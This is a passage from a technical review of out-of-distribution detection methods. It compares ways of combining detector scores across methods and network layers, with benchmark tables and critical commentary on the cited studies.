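The simplest of the three searches that Novello and colleagues compare tests all 378 pairs, which takes a few hours on a modern processor.

The second, a sensitivity analysis, draws 1,000 random sets of at most four scores and measures the AUROC of each. It labels a set "good" if its AUROC exceeds a chosen percentile, and then fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the set's members:

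log odds(good) = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ bₖ

Here bₖ is 1 if the set contains score k and 0 otherwise. A high βₖ means that sets with score k tend to be good. The four scores with the highest coefficients form 11 sets of two, three or four, and the search picks from those. The regression adds a separate contribution for each score, so a score that helps only when combined with one particular other score gets a low coefficient.

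The third is beam search. It starts with the three best single scores, adds every other score to each of them, and keeps the three best pairs. It extends those pairs to triples and then to sets of four in the same way. Beam search tests at most 234 combinations, about 1% of the 24,129 sets of two to four scores. The drawback is that it never tests a pair unless the pair includes one of the three best single scores.

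### Gains over the best single score

The table gives the best AUROC (%) that any search reached with any of the four region types from the earlier section.

| Test | Best single score | Best combination | Gain | Search and region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 90.7 | 91.1 | 0.4 | Sensitivity, vote |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 93.3 | 96.8 | 3.5 | Beam, copula |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.4 | 82.2 | 1.8 | Sensitivity, joint distribution |
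| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 86.6 | 90.7 | 4.1 | Beam, copula |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.8 | 88.3 | 4.5 | Sensitivity, joint distribution or centre-outward |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 93.0 | 95.8 | 2.8 | Beam, copula |

These figures slightly overstate the method's gains, because each row shows the best of 12 results (three searches times four region types). Over all 72 results, the average gain is 1.7 points. Sixty results are above the best single score, seven equal it and five fall below it. Four of those five are on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, where no pair beats k-nearest-neighbour distance.

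The second score often brings most of the gain. With copulas, the best pair reaches 96.7% on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, and a third score adds only 0.1 points. CIFAR-100 far-OOD is an exception, as the best pair reaches 88.7% and a set of four reaches 90.7%. Sets of more than four scores added little further improvement.

Neither shortcut reliably finds the best set. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, again with copulas, the set found by sensitivity analysis reached 88.2%, while the one found by beam search reached 85.1%. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, beam search was ahead by 2.3 points.

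### Which sets won

Beam search chose these sets for copulas. ODIN is a softmax score computed after dividing the logits by a constant and slightly altering the image.

| Test | Best single score | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | K-nearest-neighbour | K-nearest-neighbour, energy |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | Gram | K-nearest-neighbour, Gram, ViM |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | GEN | Entropy, GEN, relative Mahalanobis, ViM |
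| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | Gram | K-nearest-neighbour, Gram, ODIN with ReAct, relative Mahalanobis |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | Entropy | K-nearest-neighbour, entropy, largest logit with ASH, ODIN with ASH |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | Energy with SCALE | Energy with ASH, GEN with ReAct, largest logit with SCALE, ViM |

All six sets use both features and logits, which fits the earlier evidence that feature-based and logit-based scores miss different inputs. Each set also contains the best single score or, in the last row, a near-duplicate of it. Beam search makes this likely because it starts from the best single scores.

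The other scores in the set can be weak. ODIN with ASH has the lowest AUROC of all 28 scores on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, at 58.9%, but it is in the chosen set. Dropping the weakest scores before searching would therefore have ruled out this combination.

### The searches used OOD data from the test datasets

Novello and colleagues chose a set of scores using half of the images in each OOD test dataset and measured its performance on the other half. A set therefore cannot perform well only because it suits chance features of the images used to choose it. But the split does not test the set on a new kind of OOD input, since the handwritten digits in one half, for example, look much like those in the other.

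They also chose one set of scores for near-OOD and another for far-OOD. A deployed detector has to use a single set for both, because its user does not know which kind will come next.

The single scores have the same advantage, since the "best single score" in each column is the one of 28 that did best on that column's OOD data. The comparison with combinations is therefore reasonably fair, but a user without such data can expect lower figures for both.

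### Choosing with stand-in outliers

Outlier exposure replaces the OOD test data with other known outliers. Novello and colleagues used Tiny597 for the two CIFAR datasets. For ImageNet-200, they used ImageNet-800, which contains the other 800 ImageNet classes. OpenOOD supplies both and keeps them separate from its test datasets.

Each search used the stand-ins for real OOD data to produce a shortlist: the top 18 pairs, the 11 sets from the sensitivity analysis, or the nine best sets from beam search. The reported AUROCs, however, are for the winner from each shortlist, which was picked with validation images from the real OOD datasets.

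The next table compares the two procedures. Each gain is the average of the 12 results, in percentage points over the best single score.

| Test | Gain, search on real OOD data | Gain, shortlist from stand-ins | Results below the best single score (real / stand-in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | −0.1 | 0.0 | 4 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 / 2 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 / 1 |
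| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 / 1 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0 / 0 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0 / 7 |

The average gain falls from 1.7 to 0.7 points. The drop is largest on far-OOD data, probably because the stand-ins are photographs of objects, which are more like the near-OOD sets than like textures or digits. On ImageNet-200 far-OOD, the best pair with copulas falls from 95.2% to 92.2%, below the 93.0% of energy with SCALE. In the worst case, the joint distribution function with the sensitivity analysis scores 4.2 points below Gram alone on CIFAR-100 far-OOD.

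This comparison favors the single score in one respect, because that score was still chosen in hindsight. Someone with only stand-in outliers might not have picked Gram or energy with SCALE either.

A plot of whole shortlists, before the final pick, gives better evidence for outlier exposure. It shows the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC of each set of scores for copulas with the sensitivity analysis. For many of the sets, no single score does at least as well on both, so the stand-ins led to useful all-round combinations without using the test datasets.

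### Choosing with withheld training classes

The choice of stand-in OOD data also matters for single detectors. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors with different OOD datasets and found that their ranking could change with the dataset.

Their alternative needs only the training data. They remove some classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD. They repeat this with other random choices of classes, then keep the settings with the best average AUROC and apply them to the original network.

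The results depend on the detector. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of ReAct, which has one setting, stayed within about a point of its value with OpenOOD's own tuning data. The AUROC of PLF, which reshapes the activations with a seven-parameter function, fell from 92.7% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 far-OOD and from 95.3% to 91.9% on ImageNet-1K far-OOD. It rose by 1.3 points on ImageNet-1K near-OOD, plausibly because withheld classes resemble the remaining ones.

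Mondal and colleagues tuned single detectors, but their procedure could also be used to choose a combination. It would probably have the same bias towards near-OOD inputs. It also takes a lot of compute, since they trained 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each ImageNet-1K architecture.

### Every subset of 14 scores

An exhaustive search is possible with fewer scores. Dadalto and colleagues tested all subsets of their 14 scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, merging the p-values of each subset. The table shows the best sets of four. DICE ignores the less important weights of the last layer, and KL matching compares the softmax probabilities with those typical of each class.

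| Target | Best four scores | AUROC of the four | All 14 scores (Fisher) | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight datasets | GradNorm, ReAct, MaxCos, relative Mahalanobis | 91.4 | 89.8 | 88.4 |
| SSB-Easy | DICE, MaxCos, KL matching, ViM | 92.0 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| SSB-Hard | Softmax, GradNorm, ReAct, relative Mahalanobis | 79.7 | 75.8 | 78.2 |

SSB-Hard contains the classes closest in meaning to the training classes, and SSB-Easy contains the farthest. The best combinations of scores for these two datasets have no score in common. The choice of scores matters most on SSB-Hard, where combining all 14 does worse than using relative Mahalanobis alone, but combining the best four does better.

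The 91.4% is an upper limit for sets of four rather than a forecast, because Dadalto and colleagues chose the set using the OOD results. A user without OOD data cannot tell which of the 1,001 possible sets is best.

Dropping the worst score from the pool did not always help, consistent with the role of ODIN with ASH above. Similarly, GradNorm is in the best subset for SSB-Hard even though it is the second-worst single score there, at 63.3%. Larger subsets also did better on average and in the worst case. Dadalto and colleagues therefore recommend combining all available scores when no OOD data exist.

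Their results with ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, show that following that advice can be worse than using a single score. Fisher's rule over all scores averaged 96.1%, below the 96.8% of Mahalanobis distance alone. But Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the 14 scores on the ResNet-50, with 69.6%, and MaxCos, the best single score on the ResNet-50, reached only 94.9% on the transformer. Combining all the scores lost 0.7 points on the transformer and gained 1.4 on the ResNet-50, so it reduces the risk of picking the wrong score.

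### When combining everything fails

The protection gained by combining scores depends on most of them ranking ID and OOD inputs in the right order. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, describe a case where many do not. They applied nine detectors to CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. All nine worked when the ID data were ordinary photographs. When the ID data were images of colorectal tissue, four had AUROCs below 50%, which is worse than chance, including energy at 44% and the softmax score at 30%.

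An unweighted combination of all nine reached 68.6% on the tissue images, while the best single detector reached 79.9%. Wisell and Sekeh then measured each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample of ID and OOD tissue, and gave it the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one with 60% gets 0.2. A detector at or below 50% gets zero, so the rule discards misleading detectors instead of reversing the sign of their scores. This weighting raised the combination's AUROC to 78.7%.

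The full SABRE system also uses language models to decide which detectors to run on each image. It reached 76.3% with an average of 2.6 detectors per image. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 76.6%, so the improvement comes from the measured weights, not the language models.

*M3OOD* (2025), which trains a model to choose one detector for a new dataset, also found that averaging the scores of all detectors gave poor results. Combining all the scores is thus a sensible default when they have worked on similar data, but it can fail on a very different domain. Even a few labelled OOD examples from that domain can reveal the failure.

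### Learning the combination from OOD examples

With more OOD examples, one can train a model to learn the whole region. *COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) does this for species recognition by giving 19 measures of each image to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of thresholds to the measures, so the forest can learn curved boundaries and its output need not be monotone in the measures.

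The measures include softmax probabilities, neighbour distances and the length of the feature vector. Some use the biological hierarchy of species. One of these calculates the distance in the hierarchy between the species that the classifier predicts and the species of the nearest training images.

The table gives the share of OOD images detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Classifier | OOD images | Softmax baseline | COOD |
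|---|---|---|---|
| 8 broad groups of organisms | Objects and scenes | 19.3 | 85.8 |
| 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates | Objects and scenes | 55.3 | 94.6 |
| 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates | Other Norwegian organisms | 57.7 | 91.3 |
| 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates from elsewhere | 28.7 | 65.7 |
| 8,142 species from iNaturalist | Objects and scenes | 54.3 | 83.3 |

COOD's gains are large, but they are measured against the plain softmax probability. The best single measure on average was the softmax probability computed after dividing the logits by 2. COOD clearly beat that too, though by a smaller margin.

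The 1% figure also covers only ID images that the classifier identified correctly. COOD flags misclassified images much more often, and for the Norwegian vertebrates it flags about 4.3% of all ID images. The softmax baseline flags about 3.7%, so the comparison is still fair. The extra flags may be useful to someone who wants to catch classification mistakes.

In an analysis of the forest's decisions, the most useful measures differed between classifiers. For the classifier of eight broad groups, they were neighbour distances weighted by how mixed the neighbours' classes are. For the other two classifiers, the most useful measure was the softmax probability computed from divided logits. Hogeweg and colleagues conclude that a varied set of weak measures may be a better goal than one excellent measure.

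### A small network, and adversarial images

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units to merge 15 detectors. The 15 come from three scores and five ways of turning a network's activations into a feature vector. The scores are the softmax score, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. One of the five feature types joins activations from several layers, so the merged detector combines layers as well as scores.

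The training data were 20% of the ID images and 20% of the OOD images from each test. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the combination beat the best competing detector on all six networks tested, by 0.1 to 1.8 points of AUROC. On house numbers, its AUROC was 97% to 99%. The layer-stacked Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues did slightly better on house numbers with four of the six networks, but its AUROC fell as low as 68% on CIFAR-100.

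The gains were larger on adversarial images. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet and six attack algorithms.

| Attack | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Three scores, standard features | All 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 80.8 | 65.1 | 63.5 | 81.9 | 88.0 |
| DeepFool | 79.8 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 68.7 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 93.0 |
| OnePixel | 75.5 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 75.4 | 82.1 |
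| PGD | 0.8 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Square | 80.2 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

The softmax score fails on PGD images because of the same unusual confidence seen in the BROAD tests. A model trained on PGD images can learn to treat this confidence as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution, but a monotone region cannot represent that rule.

For the DeepFool and OnePixel attacks, combining three scores on the standard features did not improve on softmax alone. The gain came from the additional feature types. Walkowiak and colleagues suggest that the attacks target the standard features, which the classifier relies on, and leave more traces in the others.

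Neither COOD nor this detector was compared with a fixed combination of the same scores, such as Fisher's rule, so it is unclear how much of their gain comes from the OOD training examples and how much from using several scores.

### OOD types absent from training

In all of these tests, the training examples came from the same OOD sources as the test images. The forest in COOD was trained on 80% of each OOD dataset and tested on the remaining 20%, and Walkowiak and colleagues trained on samples of the same attack they tested on.

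A rule fitted to training outliers can miss other kinds of outlier. Suppose two scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the training outliers raise only the first score, by three standard deviations. The best rule for these outliers ignores the second score and detects 91% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. But if a new kind of outlier raises only the second score by the same amount, the rule detects 5% of them, no better than flagging inputs at random. An "any" vote, which needs no training outliers, detects 86% of each kind at the same false-alarm rate.

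Walkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that detectors tuned on outliers get worse when the OOD inputs come from another domain, but they give no figures. The far-OOD losses with outlier exposure are consistent with this, even though Novello and colleagues used the stand-in outliers only to choose scores, not to fit the region.

*MSAD* (2025) reports a related test on anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings. It trains classifiers to select detectors for each series, then tests the classifiers on datasets absent from training. Selecting a single detector did worse than averaging all 12, but selecting and combining several matched that average. Five detectors did about as well as all 12, which saved time.

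### Data and computing costs

The methods differ widely in how many OOD examples they need. COOD was trained on about 23,000 images of objects and scenes. Walkowiak and colleagues used 2,000 OOD images per dataset in their main tests, but their detector also beat the softmax score with only 20 in a test on CIFAR-100. Wisell and Sekeh used between 50 and 250 labelled examples, and using more did not clearly help. The AUROC was 78.1% with 50 and 75.7% with 250.

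Searching also uses up ID data, and Novello and colleagues recognise that splitting it four ways may be too much where data are scarce.

After the search, the detector must compute every chosen score for every new input. Scores based on logits need almost no extra computation, and several scores can share one pass through the network. Neighbour searches are slower. In its basic form, the local outlier factor compares every training example with every other, so doubling the training set quadruples the setup work, and each new input requires another search through the whole set. Tree-shaped indexes reduce both the setup work and the work for each new input.

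Walkowiak and colleagues also tested their detector without the local outlier factor. In 10 of 12 tests, the AUROC fell by at most 0.7 points. But with house numbers as OOD data, it fell from 97.5% to 90.6% on one network and from 97.6% to 94.0% on another. A user who drops a slow score to save time may therefore lose the only one that detects a particular kind of input.

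## How does stacking one score across layers work?

A detector can compute a single score function at several depths of the network, as with M₁, M₂ and M₃ in the grid of scores. The formula stays the same, but its input features change with depth, so the score at each depth measures a different kind of oddity.

### What changes with depth

In a convolutional network, units in early layers see only a small patch of the image and respond to edges, colours and simple textures. Units in later layers see larger areas, and the last ones respond to whole objects. Detectors usually average each channel over all positions in the image, which turns an early layer's features into a rough summary of the image's colours and textures. A large Mahalanobis distance at an early layer therefore means that the image has an unusual mix of colours and textures, while a large distance at the last layer means that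 it resembles none of the training classes.

A close-up of a fabric can therefore look odd from the first layer on. A photo of an unfamiliar animal contains ordinary fur, grass and lighting, so it may look odd only in layers near the end of the network.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) measured this progression in a 12-layer vision transformer from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They matched each layer's activity with concept words. Words for colours and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities peaked in layers 9 to 12.

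### Weights learned from OOD examples

Lee and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distance at the end of each block of layers, with separate class means and a separate covariance matrix for every block. Their detector adds up the distances:

s(x) = α₁M₁(x) + … + α_L M_L(x)

A logistic regression on the distances of 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images finds the weights that best predict which images are OOD. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

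The table gives the share of house-number images detected as OOD at a 5% false-alarm rate, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Pre-processing shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. This separated ID from OOD images better.

| Layers | Without pre-processing | With pre-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 54.5% | 92.3% |
| All blocks, weighted | 91.5% | 96.4% |

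Stacking raises detection by 37 points, but pre-processing the image and using only the last layer does just as well. With pre-processing, the other layers add only four points.

The OOD images for the regression came from the same dataset as the test images. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning the detector on adversarial images instead. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, detection of house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, and detection of LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. With a DenseNet trained on the same data, detection of LSUN stayed at 91.4%. The tuning also set the strength of the pixel shifts, so the layer weights may not explain the whole drop. A user without OOD data could not have known which of the two networks would still detect LSUN well.

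### Gram deviations, worked through for three layers

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, use no OOD examples. Their version of the Gram score takes each entry's normal range only from training images that the network assigned to the same class. The channel combinations for an image classified as a dog are therefore compared with those for training images classified as dogs. They repeat the comparison with the activations raised to powers of up to 10, which emphasises the strongest responses.

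The score takes three steps:

1. An entry inside its range contributes 0. An entry G above the range contributes (G − high)/|high|, and one below it contributes (low − G)/|low|.
2. Adding the contributions of all entries and powers gives the layer's deviation δₗ(x).
3. Dividing each δₗ(x) by its average on held-out ID images and adding up the layers gives the final score, s(x) = Σₗ δₗ(x) / E[δₗ].

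Suppose one entry in layer 1 ranged from 10 to 20 on the training dogs. A value of 26 contributes (26 − 20)/20 = 0.3, a value of 8 contributes (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2, and a value of 15 contributes nothing. The next table starts from invented layer deviations for two OOD images.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ID image | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Fabric | 30 | 8 | 1.5 | 39.5 |
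| Unfamiliar animal | 9 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| Fabric, after division | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Unfamiliar animal, after division | 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 4.15 |

Without the division, the animal's sum of 16 is barely above the ID average of 15, because layer 1's larger values obscure layer 3's signal. After the division, each layer averages 1 on ID images, so the total averages 3 and the animal's 4.15 is clearly higher. If the threshold is 5 because 95% of ID images score below it, the detector still flags only the fabric. The division equalises the layers' averages but not their spreads, so a layer whose deviations vary a lot can still dominate the sum.

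Sastry and Oore compared Gram deviations with detectors including the Mahalanobis stack, which had the advantage of tuning on OOD data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Gram deviations detected the most OOD images in 15 of 24 tests and tied in another six. The method did poorly on near-OOD pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Sastry and Oore used one block of layers at a time, the early blocks were more informative than the late ones in every test, which fits the earlier explanation that the score responds to unusual textures.

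### Taking the most unusual layer

LA-OOD, the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaces the sum with a maximum. It trains a one-class support vector machine at each layer, which draws a boundary around the ID features, and uses the highest of the layers' scores:

s(x) = maxₗ sₗ(x)

In the three-layer example, the maximum would be 3.0 for the fabric, from layer 1, and 2.0 for the animal, from layer 3. Taking the maximum applies the "any" rule to layers. The scores must be comparable across layers, so LA-OOD standardizes each layer's features before training the boundaries. LA-OOD also fine-tunes the network together with the boundaries, so it is not purely post-hoc, and some of its gains may come from the extra training.

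The table compares its AUROC (%) with the best of four other detectors. All of them used a VGG-16, a convolutional network.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-10, LA-OOD | CIFAR-100, best other | CIFAR-100, LA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 99.8 | 99.9 | 78.3 | 96.7 |
| Textures | 92.2 | 97.4 | 77.8 | 93.3 |
| House numbers | 91.7 | 97.3 | 78.4 | 87.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 87.1 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
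| LSUN | 88.0 | 87.3 | 75.1 | 72.5 |

The gains are large on simple images but disappear on complex scenes. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, LA-OOD reached 65.3% on LSUN, compared with 77.5% for ODIN.

Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier tests, including those of Lee and colleagues. The usual way of shrinking large photographs to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels leaves jagged artefacts that make the images easy to detect. With a better shrinking method, LSUN and TinyImageNet became the hardest OOD sets in most of these comparisons. The artefacts may therefore explain part of the early layers' success on those two datasets. The house-number images are already 32 × 32 pixels, so they don't have this problem.

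### Learning the normal pattern of layer scores

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin et al., 2023) presents a method for text classifiers that learns the merging rule from ID data. The method computes a score for every layer and every class. For each class, it then trains an anomaly detector, such as an isolation forest, on the lists of layer scores from that class's training texts. A new text gets one anomaly value per class, and the lowest is its final score. The detector can flag an unusual combination of layer scores even when each score is ordinary by itself.

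The tests covered more than 180 pairs of ID and OOD text datasets, in four languages and with 2 to 150 classes. The table gives the average AUROC for three scores. The third, depth, measures how central a point is among the training points. It does this by counting how many training points lie on each side of the point along many random directions.

| Score | Last layer | Plain mean of all layers | Isolation forest over all layers |
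|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 74% | 94% |
| Largest cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Depth | 66% | 84% | 89% |

Averaging a score across layers greatly improves one of the three scores but makes another much worse, while combining layers with an isolation forest improves all three. The best result, 99%, came from computing cosine similarity at each layer and combining the scores with the depth measure. This beat the best single layer, even when that layer was chosen with knowledge of the OOD data.

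In these tests the last layer was rarely the best. Darrin and colleagues say that, by contrast, earlier work on image classifiers found no significant benefit from merging layers. The results from LA-OOD and from Lee and colleagues suggest that view is too negative, at least for far-OOD images.

### One p-value per layer

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, convert each layer's score to a p-value and merge the results with the rules for combining p-values. This prevents the build-up of false alarms that comes from testing every layer separately. Fisher's rule had the lowest average FPR95 of the five rules they tried. These are its averages for k-nearest-neighbour distance with a ResNet-18 over five OOD datasets:

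| ID data | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, all layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.1 | 7.5 | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.8 | 34.8 | 83.4 | 93.3 |

The drop in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 deserves some caution, because another row of the same results contains two figures that can't both be right. Li and colleagues report that with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which amounts to Simes' rule for a single input, 20.7% of texture images pass when 95% of ID images do. The AUROC would then have to be at least 0.95 × 0.793 = 75%, but they report 65%. The figures for Fisher's rule don't contradict each other in this way, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by only about one point. The gain on CIFAR-100 is large by both measures.

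Another experiment used MSDNet, a network with a classifier at each of five depths, so energy could be computed at all five. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, AUROC rose from 77.7% at the first classifier to 85.3% at the fourth, then fell to 84.5% at the last. Merging all five scores gave 87.2%. But with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, merging made detection worse, raising the FPR95 of energy from 34.1% to 40.0%.

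### Seven kinds of network compared

Most of these tests used small convolutional networks. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested seven kinds of larger network, most of them vision transformers. CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learn from images with captions, and DINOv2, MoCo v3 and MAE learn from images alone. The seventh kind, the ordinary supervised vision transformer, learns from class labels.

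For CLIP, they used a score called maximum concept matching. It converts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and measures the cosine similarity cₖ between the phrase's features and the image's features. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the OOD score is

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ [exp(cₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities differ. To compute it at an earlier layer, they send that layer's features through the network's own final projection. For classifiers, they do the same with the final classification layer and the softmax score.

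This differs from stacking Mahalanobis distances, which computes new class means at every layer. Training fits the final projection only to the last layer's features, so an early layer may do badly because the projection doesn't suit its features, even if they contain useful information.

With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one. Exceptions included layer 3 of DINOv2, which had a lower FPR95 than the last layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also averaged the scores of every possible set of layers that included the last. Sets of three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest improvements.

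The gains depended on the network. The smaller CLIP models improved consistently, MoCo v3 and MAE moderately, and supervised transformers hardly at all. Combining many layers made detection worse for Perception Encoder and the large CLIP model ViT-L/14.

Two measurements suggest an explanation. In CLIP, the similarity between the activations of two layers drops quickly as the layers get farther apart, so each layer adds new information. CLIP's layers also often predict the same class, so their scores can support each other. In supervised transformers, activations stay similar over longer distances, and the early layers' predictions are close to uniform, so they carry little information about the class. The explanation is plausible, but seven kinds of network is a small sample for testing it.

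Their formal argument for averaging includes the false claim that the mean score of several layers has a larger gap between its ID and OOD averages than any single layer's score has. The gap of the mean score is the mean of the layers' gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, three layers with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a gap of 0.2. Averaging can help only if it reduces the spread of the scores more than it reduces the gap.

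### Choosing layers by entropy

A user without OOD data needs some other way of finding a good set of layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues use the entropy of the ID scores:

1. List the candidate sets, each with at most five layers and always including the last. A 12-layer network has 561 such sets of two to five layers.
2. For each set C, average the layer scores of unlabelled ID images.
3. Sort the averages into a histogram, where p_b is the share of images in bin b, and compute H(C) = −Σ_b p_b log p_b.
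4. Use the set with the lowest entropy.

Low entropy means that the ID scores crowd into a few bins. If the ID and OOD scores are Gaussian, with a gap g between their means and standard deviations σ_ID and σ_OOD, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(g / √(σ_ID² + σ_OOD²))

A smaller σ_ID therefore helps if g and σ_OOD stay the same, but ID data contain no information about either. A score that gives every image the same value has zero entropy, the lowest possible, and an AUROC of 50%. The rule can work only if all the candidates are reasonably informative, and requiring each set to include the last layer makes that more likely.

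Entropy is also an imperfect measure of spread. If 100 scores fill four bins evenly, the entropy is 1.39. If the bins span the full range of scores, three extreme images can push the other 97 into one bin. This lowers the entropy to 0.17, even though the 97 are no easier to separate from OOD images than before.

The support for the rule is therefore empirical. On two CLIP models, layer sets with lower entropy tended to have lower FPR95, especially when the sets were small. Selecting by entropy also worked better than selecting by other statistics, such as the standard deviation. However, random selection performed similarly on average but varied much more, which suggests that the rule mainly helps avoid unlucky choices.

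### Results for the chosen layers

The table shows FPR95 for two CLIP models, with ImageNet as the ID data. B/16 divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and B/32 into patches of 32 × 32. SUN and Places are both datasets of scenes.

| OOD data | B/16, last layer | B/16, chosen layers | B/32, last layer | B/32, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67 | 15.98 | 33.85 | 12.02 |
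| SUN | 37.41 | 45.58 | 40.99 | 28.98 |
| Places | 43.67 | 35.71 | 46.71 | 35.69 |
| Textures | 57.34 | 25.51 | 60.90 | 39.36 |
| Average | 42.27 | 30.70 | 45.61 | 29.01 |

For B/16, the average falls by more than 11 points, mostly because of Textures and iNaturalist, but SUN gets eight points worse. Meza De la Jara and colleagues suggest that early layers keep information about layout and background, which should help most with scenes. That doesn't explain why SUN, a scene dataset, gets worse. The rule chooses one set of layers for all OOD data, and we can't tell from ID images that a set that works for textures will fail on some scenes.

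The last layer alone is also a weak baseline. On B/16, a method that adds information from local image regions and modifies the network's weights without training averaged 33.1%, and choosing layers beat it by 2.4 points. On ViT-L/14, choosing layers made almost no difference (37.16% against 37.09%).

Near-OOD detection also improved, although earlier stacking methods had done poorly at it. On SSB-Hard, AUROC rose from 62.7% to 70.4%, but 83% of the images were still accepted as in-distribution at a 5% false-alarm rate. Stacking could not fix a score that tends to rank OOD images as more in-distribution than the in-distribution images themselves. On B/16, Energy had an AUROC of 36% at the last layer and 39% with chosen layers, both below the 50% expected by chance.

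The best layers changed with the ID data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues repeated the search with Pascal VOC, a smaller set of object photographs, as ID data. Only four layer sets were among the 50 best for both datasets. Those four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule was used to choose layers separately for each dataset. A shared set therefore performed almost as well, but finding it required OOD data.

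Even for one ID dataset, the best sets differed considerably. Among the ten best for ImageNet, the average Jaccard distance between two sets was 0.48, so about half of the layers used by a pair were in only one of the two sets. For two random five-layer sets that both include the last of 12 layers, the expected distance is 0.66.

### Prototype Fusion

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, skip the search and use the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage l, they average the features over the image, scale them to length 1, and compute a mean direction, or prototype, p_{l,c} for each class c. The score is

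s(x) = 1 − ⅓ Σₗ max_c z̄ₗᵀ p_{l,c}

where z̄ₗ is the image's scaled feature vector at stage l. An image whose best cosines are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96 scores 0.04, and one with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78 scores 0.19. Each stage picks its own best class, so an image can match dogs at one stage and trucks at another without penalty. Sastry and Oore's method would compare it with the predicted class at every layer.

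The table compares average AUROCs (%) with the best result from the other detectors tested. ESOOD is a later method that uses one-class boundaries at several layers, and LaREx measures how the features vary when random parts of the network are switched off.

| ID data and network | Prototype Fusion | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 92.7 (ESOOD) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 96.1 | 95.1 (ViM) |
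| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 89.0 (LaREx) |
| ImageNet, RegNet | 89.4 | 92.9 (ReAct) |

On ResNet-50 it still had the lowest FPR95, at 43.0% against 45.6% for LaREx. The paper's headline gains of 4.41 points of AUROC and 13.58 points of FPR95 are over NNGuide on RegNet, where ReAct outperformed both. The ResNet-50 comparison is also hard to interpret, because energy reached only 50% and ReAct 27%, while both scored above 80% in the other researchers' tests described earlier. Different trained weights may be the reason.

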